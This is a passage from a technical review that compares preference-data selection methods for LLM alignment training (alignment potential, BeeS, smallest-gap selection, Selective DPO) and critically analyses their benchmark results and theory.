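In their first set of experiments, Huang and colleagues selected 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, from datasets that the SimPO researchers built by sampling responses to UltraFeedback prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO. Compared with a random 40%, alignment potential raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. The gains on Arena-Hard were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Alignment potential also beat selection by either margin alone, and it stayed ahead when the team changed the reward model for Llama or trained Gemma with DPO. The gain of 2.5 points could be noise, but the others are less likely to be.

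The main experiments use a method called eva, in which the language model rewrites existing prompts into new, often harder ones. Huang and colleagues started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, generated new prompts and responses, and added the 10,000 new pairs ranked best by either reward margin or alignment potential. As a control, they added pairs from another 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

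| Model and loss | First 10,000 pairs only | Plus ordinary prompts | Plus widest reward margins | Plus highest alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 29.80% | 42.67% | 39.97% | 42.82% |
| Gemma, DPO | 54.00% | 62.56% | 63.32% | 63.88% |
| Llama, SimPO | 28.45% | 35.75% | 41.12% | 43.76% |
| Gemma, SimPO | 56.90% | 66.43% | 66.78% | 66.85% |

Alignment potential beat the reward margin by nearly three points on Llama, but by less than one on Gemma. With DPO, it was barely better than adding ordinary prompts. When the researchers selected prompts before rewriting them, alignment potential still beat the reward margin in all four settings, but ordinary prompts did better than both in three.

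Gemma trained on 30,000 selected pairs also beat Gemma trained on about 60,000 unselected ones, by 2.3 points of length-controlled win rate and 3.4 points on Arena-Hard. However, the 30,000 pairs were not a subset of the 60,000. Huang and colleagues started from 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, had language models generate more data from them, and selected from the combined set, so the comparison mixes the effect of selection with the effect of rewritten prompts. The 40% subsets are better evidence about selection alone.

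Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested alignment potential independently on UltraFeedback, with DPO. They measured win rates against the same model before preference training. On the AlpacaEval prompts:

| Selection rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.41% | 63.85% |
| Widest reward margins | 83.76% | 69.35% |
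| Alignment potential | 80.88% | 71.11% |

Selecting pairs by alignment potential beat training on all the pairs for both models. It also beat selecting by reward margin on all four benchmarks for Qwen3, but did worse on three of the four for Llama. Adding the policy margin therefore doesn't reliably improve on filtering by reward margin alone.

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping pairs that fall in the middle range on two measures: the implicit reward margin, and how much lower the pair's loss is under a model trained on a validation set. This rule beat alignment potential on all four benchmarks for Llama and on three of four for Qwen3. Like alignment potential, it leaves out strongly contradicted pairs, but it also leaves out the pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by the widest margins.

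### A convergence theorem for correct labels

Huang and colleagues also prove that choosing pairs by M₁ can speed up DPO. Their proof assumes that each prompt has a fixed list of n possible responses, the policy has a separate parameter for every response, and the reference policy is uniform. Each step trains on one pair with the best possible learning rate, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the true rewards. Under these assumptions, always choosing the pair with the largest M₁ reaches any level of error in fewer than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random.

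In the proof for a single prompt, each of the n responses has a number equal to β times its parameter, minus its reward. These numbers are all equal for the optimal policy, so their variance V measures the remaining error. One training step replaces both numbers in the chosen pair with their average, which lowers V by the square of their difference, divided by 2n.

If the pair is random, the expected squared difference is 2V, so a step multiplies V by 1 − 1/n on average. The pair with the largest M₁ consists of the highest and lowest numbers. Their difference is always at least twice the standard deviation, so its square is at least 4V, and a step multiplies V by at most 1 − 2/n. With ten responses, reducing the error to 1% of its starting value takes about 87 steps with random pairs and at most about 41 with the largest gap. In the paper's simulations with ten responses, random selection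 needed about six times as many steps as selecting the largest gap.

The theorem doesn't cover wrong labels, because the rewards that produce the labels also define the optimum. If the reward model prefers "Impis", the optimal policy does too, and choosing pairs by M₁ only helps the policy learn that preference sooner. The Zulu pair has an M₁ of 11.7, so selecting by M₁ would pick it early. The theorem supports a score that ranks strongly contradicted pairs highly, which the final metric was designed to avoid.

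It also assumes that training on one response has no effect on the probabilities of responses to other prompts, so we can't use it to determine which pairs generalise best. And it chooses a new pair after every update, whereas the experiments score the whole dataset before training.

### Parameter shrinkage and the case for wide margins

Deng and colleagues propose BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection) in *Less is More*. Their theoretical argument for it concerns how noisy labels affect a fitted reward function.

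Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and labels depend on the reward margin plus a random error. For a pair with a true margin of 2, an error-free judge would prefer the better response 88% of the time. If the error is +2 or −2 with equal probability, that rate becomes either 98% or 50%, which averages to 74%. A model that fits this average infers a margin of only about 1.05. Over a whole dataset, errors like this pull the fitted weights towards zero, which Deng and colleagues call *parameter shrinkage*.

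Selecting pairs with large measured margins pushes the weights toward larger values, for two reasons. Fewer of the selected pairs are mislabeled, and their measured margins tend to be too large, because a pair whose margin is overestimated is more likely to pass the filter. Deng and colleagues call this effect *parameter inflation* and argue that it can compensate for the shrinkage.

Nothing in the argument makes the two effects cancel. Shrinkage also mostly changes the size of the weights. If noise halves every weight, the ranking of responses stays the same, and in DPO halving β could restore the lost log-ratios. The simpler argument that wide-margin pairs have fewer wrong labels seems more convincing.

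The theory implies a practical risk, because a model that can rank every selected pair correctly can keep lowering the loss by making its margins ever larger. Deng and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models for two epochs on 6,000 large-margin pairs with β = 0.01. The models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell by more than ten points. In the Mistral run, the log-likelihood of chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. A lower learning rate or stopping after one epoch avoided the problem.

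### How BeeS scores a pair

BeeS takes its policy margins from the small selector model that Deng and colleagues trained on 2,000 random pairs, and its reward margins from a separate reward model. It then turns each margin m into a number between 0 and 1:

p = (clip(m, L, U) − L) / (U − L).

Clipping replaces any margin below L with L and any margin above U with U, so that outliers don't dominate. In the experiments, L is −2 for both margins, and U is high enough that only a few pairs exceed it. If p_r comes from the reward margin and p_π from the policy margin, the final score is

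P = p_r · p_π / [p_r · p_π + (1 − p_r)(1 − p_π)].

This is Bayes' rule for two sources that make independent errors, starting from even odds that the label is correct. Two values of 0.8 combine to 0.94 because the sources agree, while values of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5. BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest scores, excluding those with negative margins.

Deng and colleagues describe this as a strict rule that lowers a pair's priority if either margin is small. The formula is less strict because it multiplies the two sources' odds, so only a value close to zero reliably gives a pair low priority. For example, values of 0.99 and 0.3 combine to 0.98, which ranks that pair above one on which both sources give 0.8.

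The linear conversion makes low values fairly common, though. If U were 10, a margin of zero would become 0.17, even though a source that scores two responses equally should give 0.5. A policy margin of −2 or below becomes zero, which makes P zero for any reward margin below the upper limit. So the scores are useful for ranking pairs, but they are not real probabilities that the labels are correct.

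### The same pairs under three rules

In the five-translation example used for CRPO, translation A has the highest reward, D has a higher likelihood than A under the policy, and E is a poor translation that the policy is very unlikely to generate. The table shows each rule's scores for A paired with D and with E. It also includes two hypothetical alternatives with the same reward as D but different likelihoods.

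| Rejected translation | Reward margin | Policy margin | CR+ | Alignment potential | BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.37 | −4 | 22.5 | 14.5 | 0.32 |
| As good as D, as likely as A | 0.37 | 0 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 0.53 |
| As good as D, less likely than A | 0.37 | +4 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.62 | +8 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 0.99 |

To put alignment potential on CR+'s scale, we multiply the reward margin by 50 and assume that all translations are equally long. For BeeS, we clip the reward values to 0 to 0.7 and the policy values to −10 to 10, using log-likelihood differences in place of implicit reward margins. With Deng and colleagues' lower limit of −2, the pair A–D would score zero.

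The first three rows have the same reward margin and differ only in policy margin. CR+ ranks the contradicted pair first, alignment potential ranks the undecided pair first, and BeeS ranks the easy pair first.

Between D and E, alignment potential and BeeS both choose E as the rejected response. CRPO chooses D because its likelihood filter removes E. Alignment potential would also choose D if the reward margin were multiplied by less than 16 instead of 50. This would be because the policy is less certain about A–D than about A–E, not because E was filtered out. α varied so much between experiments that either outcome is plausible in practice.

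The experiments also used the rules for different purposes. CRPO chooses one pair from many responses to the same prompt, while Huang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues mostly start with one pair per prompt and choose which prompts to keep.

### Training on positive, near-zero and negative margins

Besides training a 3B model on the 2,000 pairs with the largest positive reward margins, Deng and colleagues also tested pairs with margins between −1 and 1 and pairs with the most negative margins. The labels came with the datasets, so the reward model can disagree with them, which makes the margin negative. GPT-4 judged the results on 400 test prompts each for Reddit summaries and HH dialogues, and on the original AlpacaEval for models trained on UltraFeedback.

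| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogues | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Reward margin: most positive | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Reward margin: near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Reward margin: most negative | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Policy margin: most positive | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Policy margin: near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
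| Policy margin: most negative | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
| BeeS | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Strongly contradicted pairs did great harm on all three tasks. This is strong evidence against choosing pairs only because the policy disagrees with the label, but weaker evidence against CRPO, which also requires the chosen response to have the highest reward in the pool. In this experiment, many of the pairs with very negative policy margins may also have had negative reward margins.

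Near-zero pairs did worse than random ones in all six comparisons, usually by a few points. Alignment potential favours undecided pairs, but only those with a wide reward margin, and this experiment didn't test those pairs separately.

The most surprising result was on the summaries, where selecting by policy margin alone did worse than random selection, yet adding the policy margin to the reward margin raised the win rate from 66.25% to 83.25%. This may be because the policy margin is useful for detecting harmful pairs but not for ranking the others. Deng and colleagues similarly note that only the most negative policy margins consistently identified harmful data.

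During training, the loss fell quickly on both the most positive and the most negative pairs, but stayed higher on the near-zero ones. So the model learned the contradicted preferences easily, and learning them made its answers worse. At least in this experiment, difficulty in learning those pairs doesn't explain the harm they did.

### Training on 10% of the pairs

Deng and colleagues next trained the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B. The base version had first gone through supervised fine-tuning. They used 6,000 pairs (about 10%) from each of two datasets, the original UltraFeedback and a version with new responses sampled from the Instruct model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

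| Pairs used for training | Original, base | Original, Instruct | New responses, base | New responses, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61% | 22.92% | 9.61% | 22.92% |
| Random 10% | 12.33% | 22.74% | 11.58% | 31.51% |
| Largest reward margins | 16.61% | 26.28% | 21.11% | 35.10% |
| Largest policy margins | 19.33% | 29.71% | 18.88% | 33.71% |
| BeeS | 19.53% | 30.03% | 21.67% | 36.36% |
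| Full dataset | 17.32% | 28.64% | 19.92% | 32.31% |

BeeS did better than the full dataset in every column, by 1.4 to 4.1 points. The paper describes the advantage as around four points, which fits the gains in raw win rate better than the length-controlled gains.

The gain from combining the signals is much smaller. BeeS beat the better single signal by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, and Deng and colleagues ran each experiment once, without error bars. But the policy margin was the better signal on the original responses and the reward margin was better on the new ones, so the main practical benefit of BeeS may be that one doesn't need to know in advance which signal to trust.

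The size of the gain over the full dataset also depends on the model. With 10% of the pairs, BeeS raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.00% to 26.04% for Mistral-7B and from 39.67% to 46.20% for Qwen-2.5-7B. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest model tested, it barely changed, from 49.99% to 50.20%, although the raw win rate rose by about three points. BeeS subsets also generally did better than the full dataset with three other preference losses, IPO, KTO and SLiC.

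### Selecting pairs in iterative DPO

In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses in every round and trains on them. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds with 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts each, sampling five responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. The baseline trained on all 20,000 pairs, and the BeeS version trained on only 5,000 of them. They trained the selector model only once, before the first round.

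They thought many of these pairs were redundant because pairs with the widest margin under one reward model could be ambiguous under another of similar quality.

| Round | Base, all pairs | Base, BeeS | Instruct, all pairs | Instruct, BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.64% | 16.35% | 40.51% | 42.20% |
| 2 | 23.06% | 23.79% | 42.51% | 46.40% |
| 3 | 29.03% | 32.31% | 44.51% | 48.49% |

These are length-controlled win rates. The Instruct model's raw win rate after the third round was 54.99% with BeeS and 53.12% with all pairs. (The paper's introduction swaps the 48.49% and 54.99%.)

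BeeS was slightly behind in the first round for the base model, but by the end it was ahead by three to four points for both models. The experiment has no control with 5,000 random pairs per round, so some of the improvement could come from training on fewer pairs. Random selection was far behind BeeS in the earlier 10% experiments, but those used fixed datasets.

### Later rules that favour reliable pairs

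*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (August 2026) uses the BeeS rule as a baseline and describes it as "consensus-based selection". Other recent methods also use agreement as a sign of reliability. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how far the policy agrees with a label as tanh(m_π/2), which runs from −1 to 1. The policy margin from the Zulu example gives −0.99, which means the policy confidently contradicts the label.

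In *RA-DPO* (August 2026), Wang, Raeissi and colleagues trained models to detect sexist posts, using a dataset in which six people had labelled each post. The majority label was the chosen response and the opposite label was the rejected one. They ranked the pairs by a score that gave 80% of its weight to agreement among the annotators and 20% to a measure of a fixed model's token-level certainty.

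For GPT-4o, the top 30% of pairs matched the full dataset, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.821 for both. But random selection worked about as well. The most reliable half of the pairs gave a score of 0.819, and a random half gave 0.814. Similar comparisons on two smaller models and a second dataset also showed no significant difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that a subset is enough because the task needs few examples, not because of their ranking.

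Training only on the 665 pairs whose annotators had split three against three lowered F1 from the untrained model's 0.724 to 0.653. Using only unanimous pairs could also hurt when the training set was very small. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 554 unanimous pairs gave an F1 of 0.512, compared with 0.543 for 554 random ones.

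## Training on hard pairs compared with leaving them out

Qi and colleagues train only on the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, while Gao and colleagues remove the pairs with the highest held-out DPO loss. Neither method uses a reward model to select pairs. When the models used to measure gap and loss agree, the pairs with the smallest gaps also have the highest losses. Qi and colleagues therefore train on roughly the pairs that Gao and colleagues remove first, and both papers report that training on a subset can match or beat training on the whole dataset.

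### Training on the smallest gaps

Qi and colleagues posted their method in August 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. Their selector is a Llama-3-8B model already trained with DPO, and the reference policy is the same model before DPO. They sort the pairs by signed gap and keep the lowest 10%.

They then train a different model on these pairs. In one set of experiments, they turn a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model into a reward model and test it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. In the other set, they train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO and test it on AlpacaEval 2.

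The four datasets are SHP (385,000 human preferences) and three with machine-made labels: Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). The baselines are the full dataset, a random 10%, and three other ways to choose 10%. Two of these three come from research on instruction tuning. ZIP selects text that is hard to compress, and DiverseEvol selects examples unlike those already chosen. The third is Selective DPO, the method of Gao and colleagues.

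The first table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps | Random | ZIP | DiverseEvol | Selective DPO | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.56 | 68.82 | 70.12 | 69.54 | 69.23 | 70.08 |
| Skywork | 75.88 | 71.89 | 72.83 | 73.59 | 73.06 | 78.12 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.27 | 70.18 | 72.88 | 70.63 | 71.93 | 73.91 |
| RLHFlow | 75.24 | 73.92 | 76.14 | 74.93 | 75.15 | 75.62 |

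The second gives length-controlled win rates for the models trained with DPO. The Tulu model scored 2.57% before this training.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps | Random | ZIP | DiverseEvol | Selective DPO | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.22 | 16.98 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.74 | 17.75 | 17.46 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 17.83 | 17.20 | 16.69 | 18.44 |
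| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.34 | 17.52 | 18.09 | 18.74 |

Selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps beat random selection in all eight comparisons. The leads were 1.3 to 4.0 points for reward models, but only 0.9 to 1.3 points for DPO. AlpacaEval 2 has a standard error of about 1.4 points at a win rate near 18%, so no single DPO lead is strong evidence, though it is encouraging that all four DPO comparisons favored the smallest gaps. The paper doesn't report repeated runs.

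The subset beats the full dataset less often than the paper suggests. The paper reports a figure of more than 67.5% of cases, but in the detailed RewardBench results the subset wins on 11 of the 20 scores, and on only one of the four overall scores. Adding the AlpacaEval 2 results, including raw win rates, brings the total to 18 of 28, or 64%.

Choosing the smallest-gap pairs also involved a trade-off that the overall scores don't show. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the smallest-gap subsets beat random ones for every dataset, by up to 14 points. On its reasoning questions, they did worse than random subsets for three of the four datasets and worse than the full dataset for all four. With Skywork, reasoning accuracy was 61.4% for the smallest-gap pairs, 63.4% for random ones and 83.5% for the full dataset.

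The Selective DPO column is weak evidence of how the real method performs. Qi and colleagues describe the baseline as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, but Gao and colleagues don't use reward-model uncertainty. They also keep about half of a dataset and found that training on only the very easiest pairs gave worse results, so a 10% limit would put their method at a disadvantage even if it were implemented faithfully.

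### Most of the selected pairs are probably contradicted

The selection rule takes the pairs with the most negative gaps first, although the paper describes its selected pairs as borderline cases that the model has trouble distinguishing. As explained earlier, the paper's claim that the gradient weight peaks at a gap of zero holds only if no gaps are negative.

Qi and colleagues also argue from entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the preference. Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero and the model gives each response an even chance of winning. At a gap of −5, the model is almost certain that the label is wrong, and the entropy is 0.04. Yet the signed ranking puts the pair with a gap of −5 ahead of the pair with a gap of zero. The entropy argument would support sorting by the absolute gap, which Qi and colleagues explicitly do not do.

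Also, the gradient weight in the derivation is computed from the model being trained, but the gaps come from a selector that has already finished its own training. For the new model, every pair starts with a gap of zero and a weight of one half. The derivation therefore applies only if the same pairs become difficult for the new model.

Qi and colleagues don't report how many of the selected pairs have negative gaps. But a pair with a positive gap can enter the lowest 10% only if fewer than 10% of all pairs have negative gaps, so the selector would have to agree with more than 90% of the dataset's labels, which would be unusually high. A DPO-trained model in an experiment described earlier agreed with 63.6% of the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset, and label noise alone is commonly estimated at 20–40%. So on most of these datasets, the selector probably disagrees with the label on every selected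 pair, and the method does not pick undecided pairs.

The lengths of the selected responses also suggest that the rule picks large negative gaps rather than gaps close to zero. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so short responses tend to have gaps close to zero, and a rule that picked such gaps should favour short responses. But the responses in the Skywork subset were about 7% longer than the dataset's average.

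If that is right, the results contradict those of Deng and colleagues, who found that training on the pairs with the most negative policy margins was far worse than training on random pairs.

The test of different subset sizes hints at similar harm. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on increasing shares of SHP, adding the pairs with the smallest gaps first.

| Share of SHP | RewardBench accuracy |
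|---|---|
| 5% | 62.83% |
| 10% | 70.56% |
| 15% | 71.06% |
| 20% | 70.81% |
| 30% | 69.78% |
| 50% | 69.92% |
| 100% | 70.08% |

The reported best share is 10–15%. But the results for all shares from 10% upwards are within 1.3 points of each other, and the experiments covered only reward models on one dataset, so this is weak support for a general rule.

A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the low score at 5%, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 6,100 UltraFeedback pairs that gave an accuracy of 73.27%. The 5% of pairs with the most negative gaps may be mostly mislabelled, and adding the next 5% may make up for the damage. A run on a random 5% would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

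### Checks on length, selector and dataset

The appendix tests whether the method works only because it picks long responses. Training on the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave a RewardBench accuracy of 73.02%, compared with 71.89% for random pairs and 75.88% for the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. Length could therefore account for about a quarter of the gain over random selection, and probably less, because the small-gap pairs are only slightly longer than average. Dividing each implicit reward by the response's length before taking the gap lowered accuracy to 74.16%, still well above random selection.

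The choice of selector made little difference, with selectors from the Llama, Gemma and Tulu families giving accuracies between 74.85% and 75.88% on Skywork. The selected pairs only partly overlapped with those the baselines chose. On Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, training on the pairs with the smallest gaps gave 70.52%, compared with 67.98% for a random 10% and 71.08% for the full dataset.

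These checks make it unlikely that the improvement over random selection is specific to one selector or dataset. They don't show why it occurs, because none of them separates contradicted pairs from undecided ones. An experiment could do this by sorting the pairs by absolute gap, or by removing those with negative gaps before selecting, and comparing the results with those of the signed ranking.

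### Removing the pairs with the highest loss

Selective DPO (Gao et al., ICML 2025) sorts preference pairs from easy to hard and discards the hardest. It measures difficulty by the average held-out loss described earlier, which comes from six models, each trained on half the data. On UltraFeedback, it keeps the easiest half and trains on those pairs from easiest to hardest.

This procedure is worthwhile only if some pairs are reliably harder than others. The learning order Gao and colleagues measured suggests that they are. Models learned some of the 300 test pairs almost at once and others only after more than 900 updates, and the order was similar across all 40 runs, ten for each of four models.

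Pairs are learned in a stable order across training runs, which shows that difficulty is partly a property of the pair itself. The order alone doesn't identify the source of the difficulty, because a pair that requires advanced mathematics and a pair whose label contradicts the rest of the dataset would both be learned late in every run.

A pair's difficulty is also hard to predict from its other properties. Gao and colleagues compared easy, medium and difficult pairs on response length, reward model scores and GPT-4 ratings. The difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative reward margins, but the groups overlapped heavily. This agrees with the weak correlation between policy margins and reward margins described earlier. A filter based on reward margins would therefore remove many pairs that a filter based on difficulty would keep.

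### Results on four models and two datasets

The main experiment used Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all after supervised fine-tuning. The datasets were UltraFeedback and a smaller, more carefully curated collection of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. For each combination, Gao and colleagues compared three ways of presenting the data:

- all pairs in random order, as in ordinary DPO;
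- all pairs sorted from easy to hard;
- only the easiest pairs, in random order (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of the Argilla data).

Checkpoints from throughout training were tested on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. A reward model was used to compare their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the results were averaged over three runs.

In the sorted runs, all four models improved on both datasets while training on the easy pairs, then got worse once training reached the hard ones. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points overall. Shuffling the easy pairs gave about the same results as sorting them, so the benefit comes mainly from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order.

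The checkpoints also control for the amount of data. A model halfway through a random-order run has trained on a random half of the pairs, and it did worse than a model trained on the easiest half. The test was also somewhat stricter because the researchers tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and then reused it for the other two conditions.

The next table shows the final results on UltraFeedback with the standard benchmark judges. It includes two DPO variants: SimPO, which uses a length-normalised reward, and WPO, which gives more weight to responses the current policy is likely to generate.

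| Method | Mistral: length-controlled | Mistral: raw | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Llama: length-controlled | Llama: raw | Llama: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 6.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% | 22.0% | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| WPO | 24.4% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
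| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 9–16 points on AlpacaEval 2 is in raw win rate, which rose by 9.8 points for Llama and 16.4 for Mistral. The length-controlled gains are still much larger than the benchmark's standard error, but they are smaller, at 6.7 and 12.0 points, so some of the raw gain comes from longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. On Gemma and Qwen, Selective DPO had a higher raw win rate than SimPO and WPO but a similar length-controlled one.

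Two details probably make the gain look larger than it is. The DPO scores come from the SimPO paper, so other differences in training may contribute to the gain. The decision to keep 50% of UltraFeedback came from the earlier curves, which used the same AlpacaEval 2 prompts as the final test. Neither seems big enough to explain a gain of 12 points. Both models also improved by more than six points on Arena-Hard, which is reassuring because Arena-Hard uses different prompts.

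### Wrong labels or limited capacity

Gao and colleagues believe that the hardest pairs hurt because they exceed the model's capacity. They tested three other explanations, all with Mistral-7B on the Argilla data.

The first was label noise, which they tested by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still fell, which rules out only the possibility that most of these labels were backwards. If 30% of the hard pairs were mislabelled, flipping every label would raise the error rate to 70%, and wrong labels could hurt both runs. If exactly half were mislabelled, flipping would leave the error rate unchanged. Flipping also can't help with pairs whose two responses are equally good, since neither label is right.

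The test is weaker still because it used the Argilla collection, which is known for its quality. UltraFeedback is known to contain mislabelled pairs, and training on the hard pairs hurt performance more there. Label noise may therefore be a minor problem in Argilla but a larger one in UltraFeedback, which produced the headline gain.

A separate baseline on UltraFeedback is a fairer test of whether label errors explain Selective DPO's gain. It used a reward model to find suspicious labels and flipped only those. This raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than Selective DPO did. Assuming that every label has a 40% chance of being wrong didn't help. The errors that a reward model can detect are therefore not enough to explain the gain, but a reward model will miss errors that it shares with the original labels.

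The second explanation was forgetting. If hard pairs are very different from easy ones, a model that sees the hard pairs last might lose what it learned earlier. The researchers mixed some randomly chosen pairs into every batch of the sorted run so that the model kept seeing easy ones. This didn't improve the results. The third explanation was a badly chosen learning rate, but neither raising nor lowering it prevented or delayed the decline.

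The paper's appendix gives some support to the label-noise explanation. It shows three pairs from each of three difficulty levels. In the easiest pairs, the chosen response is clear and the rejected one is written in a babbling, childish style. Pairs at the 60% mark are labelled correctly but require skills such as adding very large numbers or translating from Japanese to Filipino. Gao and colleagues consider two of the three hardest pairs mislabelled. In one of them, the prompt asks for punctuation to be added to a short phrase. The rejected response does this, while the chosen one adds a long travel description that the prompt didn't request.

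Nine examples are too few to show how common each kind is, but they suggest that pairs are hard for different reasons at different points in the ranking. The pairs where performance begins to fall may be too difficult for the model, while those at the very end may be wrong.

### The best share of data for larger models

The strongest evidence for the capacity explanation comes from comparing models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the Argilla data, sorted from easy to hard. They did ten runs per size, fitted a parabola to the win rate over the course of training, and took its peak as the best share of data to use.

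| Model size | Best share of the data |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

The labels are the same for all three models, so label noise alone can't easily explain why the best share grows with model size. The larger models seem able to learn from pairs that harm the smaller ones.

Bad labels could also cause some of the harm, alongside limited model capacity. Suppose that 15% of the pairs have bad labels, and that a further 21% are too difficult for the 3-billion-parameter model but only a further 4% are too difficult for the largest one. This would give the observed shares of 64% and 81%, and the best share would level off at 85% however large the model became. Testing still larger models, or repeating the experiment after careful relabelling, could separate the two causes.

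The exact percentages are also uncertain because they are peaks of fitted curves, not measured optima, and come from one model family and one small dataset. The best share of UltraFeedback for a 14-billion-parameter model, for example, may not be 81%.

### The cost to mathematics

Leaving out hard pairs can also remove the examples of a particular skill. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with DPO, by 6.1 points for Llama, 2.4 for Qwen and 0.8 for Gemma.

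Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's result. Many of the discarded pairs involve mathematics, and the trained model often gives the right answer in a conversational form that the test doesn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%, close to ordinary DPO's score.

The best cut-off therefore depends on which abilities are measured. AlpacaEval 2 mostly measures the quality of general answers, so a cut-off tuned on it may be too strict for a model that also needs to do mathematics. Training only on the hardest pairs does not seem to solve this, since it led to poor reasoning scores in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

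### Prompts that the model answers badly

A pair can also be hard because the model can't write a good response to the prompt. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such prompts in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, another version of *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, discussed earlier. They defined hard prompts as the quarter of UltraFeedback prompts with the lowest average reward, and made each pair from the best and worst of five responses.

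They first trained models on only the hardest quarter of the prompts, then on random samples of the easier prompts, each the same size as the hardest quarter. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For models trained on easier prompts, it gives the average over three samples.

| Training prompts | Tulu-3-8B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 17.6% | 23.8% |
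| Hardest quarter | 24.2% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
| Same number of easier prompts | 29.5% | 28.6% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts improved all three models, so they aren't harmful by themselves, but they helped Tulu and Mistral less than easier prompts did. For Tulu, the gap between hard and easier prompts was 5.3 points, about twice the 2.6-point spread among the three runs with easier prompts, which scored between 28.2% and 30.8%.

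For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap almost disappears. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capacity, but Tulu-3-8B is built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the two differ in later training rather than size. The result therefore suggests that a prompt can stop being a problem once a model has learned to answer it reasonably well. This differs somewhat from the effect of size that Gao and colleagues found.

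Adding the hardest quarter to the easier three quarters slightly lowered the scores of both Tulu and Mistral. Xiao and colleagues then varied how many hard prompts to remove. Tulu's win rate peaked when they removed 30%, and for Mistral they removed 50%.

| Training prompts | Tulu: AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu: Arena-Hard | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 39.2% | 29.2% | 20.1% |
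| Random prompts removed | 33.5% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 19.3% |
| Hardest prompts removed | 36.9% | 39.8% | 31.0% | 20.6% |

Training without the hard prompts scored about two points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training on the full set, but the share of prompts to drop for Tulu was chosen on that same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the gain was about half a point, well within the noise. It is safer to conclude that dropping hard prompts does not reduce quality than that it improves the model.

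The researchers also tried to make hard prompts more useful, using the Tulu model. Training from easy to hard scored 33.8%, compared with 34.4% for the full set. This matches the finding for Selective DPO that order matters little.

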